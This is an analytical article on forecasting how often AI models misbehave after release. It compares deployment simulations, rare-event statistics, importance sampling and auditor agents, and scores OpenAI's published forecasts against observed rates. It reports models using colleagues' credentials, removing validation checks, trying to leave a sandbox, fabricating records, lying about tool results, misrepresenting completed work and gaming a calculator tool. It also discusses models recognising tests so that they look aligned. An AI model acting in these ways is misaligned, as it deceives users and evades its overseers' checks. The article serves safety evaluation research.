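The models also had to answer without searching the web. Search made the questions almost trivial, so the results are a poor guide to a product that can search the web.

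For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

The smaller improvement is probably the better guide. Like the challenging prompts, these conversations are weighted towards earlier models' mistakes, which a new model may avoid without being more accurate overall. Users also can't flag errors they don't notice, and these probably include the most convincing ones. Neither measure records how confident the reply sounded.

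### The two forecasts closest to calibration

Williams and colleagues forecast two related behaviours for GPT-5.4. One was fabricating facts that the model's own reasoning contradicts. The other, "conceals uncertainty", was presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. Across the study as a whole, they found no evidence that their forecasts beat the previous-rate baseline.

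| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of previous-rate baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x | 1.2x |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4x | 1.01x |

GPT-5.2's rate would have been a more accurate forecast in both cases. The rate of fabricated facts was forecast to fall by more than half but rose by 20%. The rate of concealed uncertainty was forecast to rise by 39% but barely changed. Sampling error is too small to explain either miss. If the simulation had about 200,000 replies, even the lower forecast was based on roughly 250 labelled replies, which gives a standard error of about 6% of the forecast rate.

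A clerical mistake at first hid the simulation's failure on fabricated facts. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7. With that figure, the previous-rate baseline would have been wrong by a factor of 4.4, and the simulation would have looked better. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and corrected and disclosed it even though the correction made their method look worse.

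OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5. If models concealed uncertainty at about the rate observed for GPT-5.4, researchers would need about 280,000 replies from each model to distinguish a 10% fall from sampling error.

Even a perfect forecast of fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty would not be a forecast of calibration. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and only 700 are right. Its confidence is 25 points too high, but if its reasoning contained no doubts, none of the 300 errors would count as a fabricated fact or as concealed uncertainty. A reply that hides real doubt, however, counts as concealed uncertainty even if the answer is correct. Neither category includes hedging about things the model knows.

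### What a direct forecast would need

No developer appears to publish forecasts of its models' calibration. The hallucination section of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card doesn't include the new models' calibration error or a prediction of what it will be in use.

A developer could use deployment simulation to select factual questions at random from past traffic, have the candidate answer them with the search tools and effort level that users will have, and check each answer against reliable sources. Asking the candidate for a numerical confidence in live conversations would disrupt them, so a grader could instead sort replies by wording into confident answers, hedged answers and abstentions. The developer might then forecast that the candidate will abstain on 4% of factual questions, and that 93% of its confident answers and 70% of its hedged ones will be right.

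Checking the answers would take the most work. With 200 confident answers from each model and an accuracy of about 75%, a difference of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. With 2,000 answers from each, the developer could detect a difference of about 3 points, but people or a grader with search would have to check 4,000 answers before release and thousands more afterwards to score the forecast.

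## How can failures too rare to appear in a sample be forecast?

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a deployment simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues give this example as a limit of their method. A service that handles a billion conversations a day would still produce about 100 such failures daily.

### What a clean sample proves

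If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is about e^(−*pn*), which is about 5% when *pn* is 3. A developer that sees no failures in *n* conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 1 million conversations contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate in the example. To lower the limit to 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

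Public safety tests can be too small to reveal rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful replies could be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of showing no failures on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

The rule works only if the sample represents future use and the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The rule also can't show which of two models is safer when neither sample contains a failure, so it helps little in forecasting a change.

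### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

The prediction by Williams and colleagues that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above about 0.003% assumes that their audit finds any kind that appears at least 10 times in the sample. To calculate this threshold, they also assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any that exceeded it. Divided equally, that leaves 0.5% for each kind. The threshold, *θ*, is the lowest rate that satisfies

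Pr[Binomial(*N*, *θ*) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10

where *N* is the number of conversations, about 700,000. For such rare events, the probability depends almost entirely on the expected count, *Nθ*. The chance of fewer than 10 occurrences falls to 0.5% when the expected count is 20, so *θ* is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

This threshold is almost seven times the rule-of-three limit for the same sample, mostly because the audit requires 10 occurrences. If it required only one, the threshold would be 0.76 per 100,000. The assumed number of new kinds matters much less, since assuming 100 would raise the threshold only to 3.4 per 100,000.

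The 700,000 conversations came from real use of GPT-5.4 after its release. The same calculation for a simulation of 200,000 replies gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000, so a developer can rule out less before release.

The audit found no new kind of misalignment, but this result depends on the assumption that it finds everything that occurs 10 times. Suppose it detects each occurrence with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. It would then miss all 10 about 11% of the time, or about 60% of the time if the probability were 5%. Detecting one occurrence might not be enough either, because reviewers also have to recognise it as a new kind. If they needed to see 10 examples and the audit detected only a fifth of occurrences, the threshold would rise fivefold, to 14 per 100,000. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an auditing model that can't identify why a behaviour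 is wrong will probably miss it every time.

The audit's only known success is calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 showed about 35 times per 100,000 replies, or roughly 250 times in the full sample. This is weak evidence about how well the audit works for behaviours that occur only 10 times.

The threshold calculation assumes that the audit misses no kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI could test this by inventing 20 kinds and planting 10 examples of each among the conversations. Even if the audit found all 20 kinds, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

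### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply will show a given behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 replies to a query are harmful, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%.

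The chance of at least one failure when a model answers *n* queries once each is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*. The largest of these probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose that out of 100,000 queries, one has an elicitation probability of 50% and each of the others has one in a billion. The single query accounts for almost all the risk, but a random test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including it. Small probabilities can add up too. If all 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

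Jones and colleagues forecast risk at scale by predicting how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They define *Q*(*n*) as the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. A test of 1,000 queries gives estimates of *Q*(100) and *Q*(1,000), but *Q*(100,000) has to be extrapolated.

They first convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. The researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. For the score *ψ* that corresponds to *Q*(*n*), this means

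log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the 10 highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of *n*. Because the slope *a* is negative, each tenfold increase in *n* shrinks log *Q*(*n*) towards zero by the same factor. The invented example below shows how quickly the risk can rise.

| Number of queries, *n* | *Q*(*n*) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
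| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third from each row to the next, from −6 to −4, then to −2.7 and −1.8. A model that looks almost perfectly safe in a test of 1,000 queries would have a weak point at 100,000.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

The researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. In most tests they measured the probability that a Claude model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. In a second experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led the model to choose a misaligned answer, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice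 questions.

For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table shows the average errors converted to factors.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: largest elicitation probability | 50x | 250x |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a set level | 6x | 4,500x |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one failure | 20x | 330x |
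| Misaligned choices: largest elicitation probability | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11x | 13,000x |

The extreme-value fit did better on all five, but an average error of 50x is large. For the largest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the 50x average, the remaining 28% were typically off by a factor of more than 3,000. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for harmful information were within a factor of 10.

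Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error from about 105x to 22x. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the extreme-value fit underestimated the largest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and counted those containing a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were correct 75% of the time about whether the largest probability would exceed 50%. But a few hundred replies per query are too few to measure probabilities much below one in several hundred, which leaves less room for large errors.

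These experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries but lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test queries and later queries from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low.

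To forecast the effect of an upgrade, a developer could fit one line for the current model and another for the candidate, using the same queries. The candidate might look safer at 1,000 queries but be more dangerous at a billion because its line rises faster. Jones and colleagues forecast each model's behaviour separately and did not try to predict the change between versions.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

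Measuring elicitation probabilities requires many samples. If a query produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 100,000 replies to see 10 harmful ones. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing replies from a different distribution in which failures are common, then giving each failure a smaller weight to correct for this.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make tiny language models choose a particular token. They ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs. Searching for inputs that favoured the token, then correcting the estimate for that search, worked better than plain sampling or extrapolating from the model's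 internal activations.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the query fixed and changed the model instead. They compared a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference while the model was writing. This produced an unsafe version that gave harmful replies much more often. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are *k* replies from the unsafe version, the estimate for the original model is

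(1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] · *h*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to the reply, and *h* is 1 if a grader labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 500 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under that version as under the original. Each harmful reply has a weight of 1/5,000, so the 500 weights add up to 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 replies gives an estimate of one in 10,000.

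On five small open models, this matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests when the researchers took one reply to each, using the most likely token at every step. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19% in Phi-4, another small model, so a developer has to test many wordings. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had versions in both groups. Predicting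 the worst case among entirely new requests would be harder.

Grading errors can also distort the estimate more under importance sampling. In the example above, suppose the grader wrongly labels one harmless reply as harmful, and that reply is equally likely under both versions. Its weight is 1, so it adds one in 1,000 to the estimate, which is 10 times the true rate. If the original model has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, the sample will probably contain no examples of it, and the estimate will be too low.

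The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which developers have but most outsiders don't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents one that needs only the model's replies. The researchers start with random prompts, keep those whose replies came closest to the failure (say, a tenth), generate similar prompts, and repeat. If it takes four steps to reach the failure, its probability is about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long outputs. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often this happens in deployment.

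### Oversampling risky conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for deployment simulation, in which the developer would replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky and catches 90% of the failures. The failure rate among risky conversations is then 9 in a million. A simulation of 500,000 risky conversations would contain 4.5 failures on average, whereas 1 million randomly chosen conversations would contain 0.1. The developer would then multiply the rate among risky conversations by 1% to get their contribution to the overall rate.

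The forecast depends on the developer's belief that the filter misses few failures, and simulating another 500,000 unmarked conversations wouldn't confirm that belief. Even if none of them failed, the rule of three would only limit their failure rate to 6 in a million, which is 60 times the true overall rate.

### Agents that search for failures

OpenAI also uses auditor agents, AI systems that look for ways to make a model misbehave, and gives them considerable computing power, according to its post on measuring alignment. An auditor changes a task or its environment, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. Audits have found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data. In one case, a model fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

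A search like this can find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss. OpenAI also checks whether its safeguards would catch them. When a finding exposes a gap in its tests, OpenAI turns it into a fixed test that it can run on later models. The results would show whether an upgrade had made that particular weakness better or worse.

An audit does not show how often a failure will happen in use. If an auditor produces a failure on its 5,000th attempt, that doesn't mean the rate in ordinary use is one in 5,000, because the auditor was learning as it went and chose situations that users may never create. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to matter and miss common ones by testing the wrong situations.

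Wu and Hilton note that any method of searching for bad inputs can become importance sampling if the weights can be calculated. For an auditor, the weight would compare how likely a situation is in real use with how likely the auditor was to create it, and both probabilities are hard to know.

A developer can sometimes estimate part of a rare failure's rate from records of how often its trigger occurs. Suppose an auditor finds that when a model's login expires during a task, the model uses a colleague's credentials in one run out of 50. If logins expire in one of every 20,000 real tasks, this failure should occur about once in a million tasks. The total rate could be higher, because the model might also use a colleague's credentials in other situations.

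### Uses that no old conversation contains

New abilities make rare failures even harder to forecast. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million conversations of the kinds people already have. An upgrade then lets it manage bank accounts. This soon makes up 1% of its conversations, and it fails in one of every 10,000 of them. The overall failure rate is now about 1.1 per million, 11 times the old rate. No number of old conversations would have revealed the increase. To forecast it from old evidence, a developer would have to make one of the assumptions below.

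| Method | Assumption about the new uses |
|---|---|
| Clean sample and rule of three | They fail no more often than the old ones, or are too rare to affect the total. |
| Audit threshold | Any new kind of failure they cause would also appear in old conversations. |
| Extreme-value fit | Their highest elicitation probabilities lie on the line fitted to old queries. |
| Importance sampling | The developer knows how common each new situation will be, and the sampling reaches the failures it causes. |
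| Auditor agents | The auditors think of the new uses, and someone else estimates how common they will be. |

The assumption behind the extreme-value fit is especially doubtful, because a model managing a bank account can fail in ways that no chat query could reveal. Auditors depend least on old conversations, since they can build a simulated bank and test the model in it, but they still can't predict what customers will ask for.

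Developers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by releasing the new ability to a small group first. If 30,000 conversations about bank accounts contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate for that use. A developer could also fit the extreme-value line to those conversations. Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probability so far to estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. The first users may be more careful or more technical than later ones, so the developer would need to repeat the forecast as the group grows.

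## How are forecasts checked after release, and how accurate have they been?

To check a forecast, the developer runs the same graders, with the same instructions, on the candidate's own conversations after release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues chose the period in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release, which kept them from trying several two-week periods and reporting the one that best matched the forecast. The paper doesn't explain the one-week delay, but the first days after a release are probably unusual because many people are trying out the new model.

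The researchers check whether the model showed an important kind of misbehaviour that they hadn't listed, whether each listed behaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. A forecast can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. For example, if a developer predicts a rise from 10 to 12 per 100,000 and the rate reaches 60, the direction is right but the forecast is too low by a factor of five.

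### Two ways to score a rate

Symmetric multiplicative error is the larger of predicted/observed and observed/predicted. For hateful content from GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25.1 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 39.0, so the error was 39.0/25.1, or 1.55x. The previous-rate baseline, which assumes no change from GPT-5.2, gave 17.9, for an error of 2.18x.

This score is easy to read, but it ignores how many cases lie behind each rate. If a forecaster expects two cases and sees six, the error is 3x, which could easily be chance. For their statistical tests, Williams and colleagues therefore used binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. The loss per reply is

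−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the predicted rate, *q* is the observed rate and the logarithms are natural. Lower is better. On average, forecasters get their best score by stating the rate they really expect, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

When rates are this small, the forecast's loss minus the baseline's is approximately

(*p* − *b*) − *q* log(*p*/*b*)

where *b* is the baseline's prediction. For hate, this is 0.000072 − 0.000132, or about −6 × 10⁻⁵. The forecast therefore did better than the previous rate by 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reply. That looks tiny, but over 700,000 replies it adds up to 42, which means that the observed count was e⁴² times as probable under the forecast as under the baseline. The forecast was still clearly too low. A perfect one would have gained 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the simulation achieved nearly two-thirds of the possible improvement.

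The two scores can rank forecasts differently because likelihood gives more weight to common behaviours. An error of a given factor lowers the likelihood score 100 times as much for a behaviour that is 100 times as common. On extremism, the simulation was off by 3.5x and the previous rate by 5.1x, but the simulation's gain in likelihood was less than a quarter of its gain on hate.

Likelihood scoring also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. Predicting twice the true rate *q* raises the penalty by about 0.31*q* over a perfect forecast, while predicting half of it raises the penalty by about 0.19*q*. This is arguably the wrong way round for a safety forecast, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

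### The GPT-5.4 forecast from registration to result

Williams and colleagues registered their predictions on 6 March 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They also registered three hypotheses: that the simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline, that it would beat a forecast from challenging prompts, and that no new kind of misalignment would appear above a set rate. The registration came before the outcome period, which ran from 12 to 26 March. According to the paper, it also came before GPT-5.4's release, but the outcome period was due to start seven days after release, which implies a release on 5 March.

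After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, keeping the same categories, outcome period, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests. The team says nobody on it looked at the outcomes until 21 April, which would have prevented the researchers from fitting the predictions to the results, but outsiders cannot verify this. GPT-5.4 had also been in public use for more than six weeks by then, so general impressions of the model could have influenced which improvements the team made.

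The revision didn't improve every forecast. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4, so the forecast went from being too low by a factor of 1.36 to being too low by a factor of 1.74.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered figures. They had miscalculated the forecasts from challenging prompts and miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. They corrected both and published results for all three stages. In the table, a negative difference means the simulation had the lower average loss.

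| Stage | Against previous rate: difference (× 10⁻⁵) | p-value | Against challenging prompts: difference (× 10⁻⁵) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. For each category, the researchers subtracted the other method's loss from the simulation's. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore counts how many of the possible sign combinations favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result does. The comparison with challenging prompts covers nine categories, which gives 512 combinations. In the corrected analysis, 24 of them met this criterion, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

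The comparison with the previous rate provides no evidence that the simulation is better, but it doesn't show that it is worse. Three of the 20 categories dominate the result. The simulation did worse by 100 × 10⁻⁵ on fabricated facts and by 57 × 10⁻⁵ on calculator hacking, and better by 97 × 10⁻⁵ on lying about tools. None of the other differences exceeded 14 × 10⁻⁵. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. The copying mistake accounts for the whole change from −7.8 to +3.2. A test that depends so heavily on three behaviours could easily have missed a modest advantage.

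The evidence that the simulation forecasts better than challenging prompts is stronger but still tentative. The simulation forecasts behind the p-value of 0.006 were made without knowledge of the outcomes, but the challenging-prompt forecasts they were compared with were miscalculated, which made the comparison too easy. The p-value of 0.047 comes from the corrected comparison, but the researchers made the correction after seeing the outcomes and say the result should not count as confirmatory. That result also depends partly on non-violent wrongdoing, where the challenging-prompt forecast was extremely low because GPT-5.4 had passed every test prompt. Leaving out that category raises the p-value to 0.094.

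### A correlation of 0.91 and only 11 wins in 20

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and observed rates across 60 forecasts (20 categories in each of three upgrades). When rates vary widely between categories, a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by predicting that common behaviours will stay common and rare ones rare. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000. For that upgrade alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous rates are used as the forecast.

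The simulation had a lower loss than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories. Their typical errors were similar, with geometric means of 1.75x for the simulation and 1.80x for the baseline. The methods differed more on individual behaviours, and the table shows eight that earlier sections have not covered in full.

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of previous rate |
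|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04x | 3.2x |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| Voicing evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2x | 4.7x |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5x | 1.9x |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1x | 1.01x |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2x | 1.4x |
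| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0x | 2.5x |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x | 3.2x |

The simulation's clearest success was its forecast of how often a model lies about tools, by misstating or inventing their results. This behaviour became more than three times as common. The forecast was almost exactly right, whereas a developer that relied on the old rate would have missed the increase.

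The large errors are more worrying. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The simulation predicted that emotional reliance, where a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself, would fall slightly, but the observed rate more than doubled.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5x, and in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that the simulation is most useful when behaviour changes a lot. But the comparison favours the simulation, because the previous rate was by definition wrong by at least 1.5x in those 11 categories. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

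Before release, the developer knows how large a change the simulation predicts. In eight categories, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by at least 1.5x, but it was closer than that rate to the new model's observed rate in only four of them. A large predicted change was not a reliable sign that the simulation would be more accurate than the previous model's rate.

Part of the problem is that the simulation consistently overestimates or underestimates some rates. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the incumbent's observed rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the incumbent's. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, so the corrected forecast is 17.8 × 25.1/14.3, or 31.2, which reduces the error from 1.55x to 1.25x. Across the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures for both simulations, the correction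 reduces the typical error from 1.48x to 1.39x. Using the incumbent's observed rate as the forecast gives a typical error of 1.63x. These comparisons use outcomes that are already known, so only a future upgrade could test the correction fairly.

### Calculator hacking

An audit of simulated conversations could have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but the researchers ran it only after they knew about the behaviour. By the time of GPT-5.4, the behaviour was on OpenAI's list and had its own grader. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's observed 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2 in use. At that rate, a simulation of about 200,000 replies should have contained about 70 cases, but the forecast corresponds to about three, and chance can't explain a gap this large.

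The cause was probably the mismatch between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. Behaviour that depends on a tool is especially sensitive to such differences. If the simulated browser is missing or comes with different instructions, the misuse may not appear. The paper doesn't identify the exact difference.

The case shows that finding a behaviour is different from predicting how often it will occur. An audit can succeed with a handful of examples, but forecasting the rate requires a simulation that produces the behaviour as often as the real product does.

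In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that it saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of Sol. OpenAI had improved the simulation by then, so this result deserves more trust than the earlier figure of 1.7. But the simulation of GPT-5.4 had also shown almost no calculator hacking, so a count from Sol's live traffic would be much better evidence that the behaviour has gone.

### What spoils a check

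A correct forecast can look wrong if the developer changes the product during the outcome period, as OpenAI did during the deployments in the study. If a developer correctly predicts 30 violations per 100,000, but rewrites the system prompt halfway through a two-week period and the rate falls to 10, the average is 20 and the forecast appears to be off by 1.5x. The developer could avoid this by recording the date of each change and scoring the days before and after it separately.

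Changes in how people use the models have a similar effect. The GPT-5.2 conversations behind the forecast date from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, so they include the winter holidays. The outcomes came from mid-March, at least 40 days after the last of those conversations. If more students were asking for help with essays in March, some rates would change even if the two models behaved identically.

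The forecast and the check also have to count replies at the same stage. OpenAI's forecast for Sol covered violations in the model's replies before safeguards filtered them. If the later check counted only replies that got past the filters, the forecast would seem too high, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model was better behaved than expected.

A new grader can make old and new rates impossible to compare. Between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI increased the number of categories that its monitor of coding agents tracks from 6 to 11. OpenAI says only that the severity levels are similar to those in earlier cards. A rise in flags could therefore mean that Sol behaved worse than predicted or that the monitor covered more kinds of behaviour. Running the old monitor on a sample of the new traffic would show which explanation is right.

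### Which later forecasts has OpenAI scored?

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI didn't score its forecasts of disallowed content or misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its simulation. When GPT-5.5 answered prefixes from its own past conversations, OpenAI found median errors of 1.2x and 1.5x. These results are encouraging, but the task is easier than forecasting, because a real forecast has to rely on conversations with an older model.

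OpenAI could have tested the new method on the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 by having GPT-5.5 answer GPT-5.4's old prefixes. Williams and colleagues had done the same for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, long after those models came out. Such a test would have shown how accurate the new simulation was when the conversations differed, though it would not have checked the accuracy of the published numbers.

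OpenAI promised to prioritise fair checks, but the safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card don't score the forecasts for Sol in ChatGPT. The card came out eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, which was long enough for a two-week outcome period. OpenAI had earlier checked one forecast for Sol by monitoring its own staff's coding work with the model, and found increases in severe misbehaviour similar to those in the simulation.

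The Astra card reports a check on the simulator, in which models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored almost equally often in simulated and real coding tasks. OpenAI says this adds to its confidence in the method. But the same simulation produced much more evaluation awareness than the original traffic, so it looked realistic on one measure but less so on the other. Neither measure shows whether the predicted rate of severe misbehaviour, 0.063% of tasks for Astra, was right. OpenAI should have the data to find out, because it monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools.

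For the next release, GPT-6.2, the card highlights that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra but don't include a score for any earlier forecast. GPT-5.4 is still the best-documented case, and one upgrade is too few to establish how accurate the method usually is.

### The objection from evaluation awareness

Mowshowitz's criticism of tests in general also applies to simulations. He expects evaluations to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. He argues that if a new model gets about the same alignment scores as the old one, developers are losing ground.

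Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of test runs at one high effort level and in 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI's Astra card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days to test the model.

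OpenAI's main reply is that simulations built from real conversations look much less like tests. The Decoder overstated this when it wrote that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested", since the measured rates of awareness for GPT-5.2 were low but not zero. Excluding runs in which a model voices suspicion, as OpenAI did for Astra, helps only if models put their suspicions into words.

Checking forecasts after release more directly addresses the objection that a model may behave well in the simulation because it suspects a test. If it then behaves worse with real users, its rate of misbehaviour will be higher than forecast, which can reveal the problem even if the model never mentions its suspicions. The check works less well for misbehaviour that the grader can recognise only from the model's written reasoning, because a model that hides its intentions would look good both before and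 after release.

### Can outsiders check a forecast?

Outsiders can make their own forecasts by replaying WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. In the study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat had a mean error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for forecasts from private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, answer about 100,000 WildChat prefixes, and compared the rates of 19 behaviours in the answers with estimates from at least 200,000 real conversations per model. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, lower than the 0.91 in the Williams study, although the two studies covered different models.

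In the larger experiment, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider predicted 50 violations per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 550. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but far too imprecise to check a predicted rise of 40%.

WildChat revealed differences between models better than its age might suggest. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each behaviour, and the rankings from WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with those from actual use. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when continuing the old conversations, at a rate similar to that in actual use, even though the models in the original conversations predate that behaviour. An outsider with a grader or audit that recognised the behaviour could therefore have discovered it without private data.

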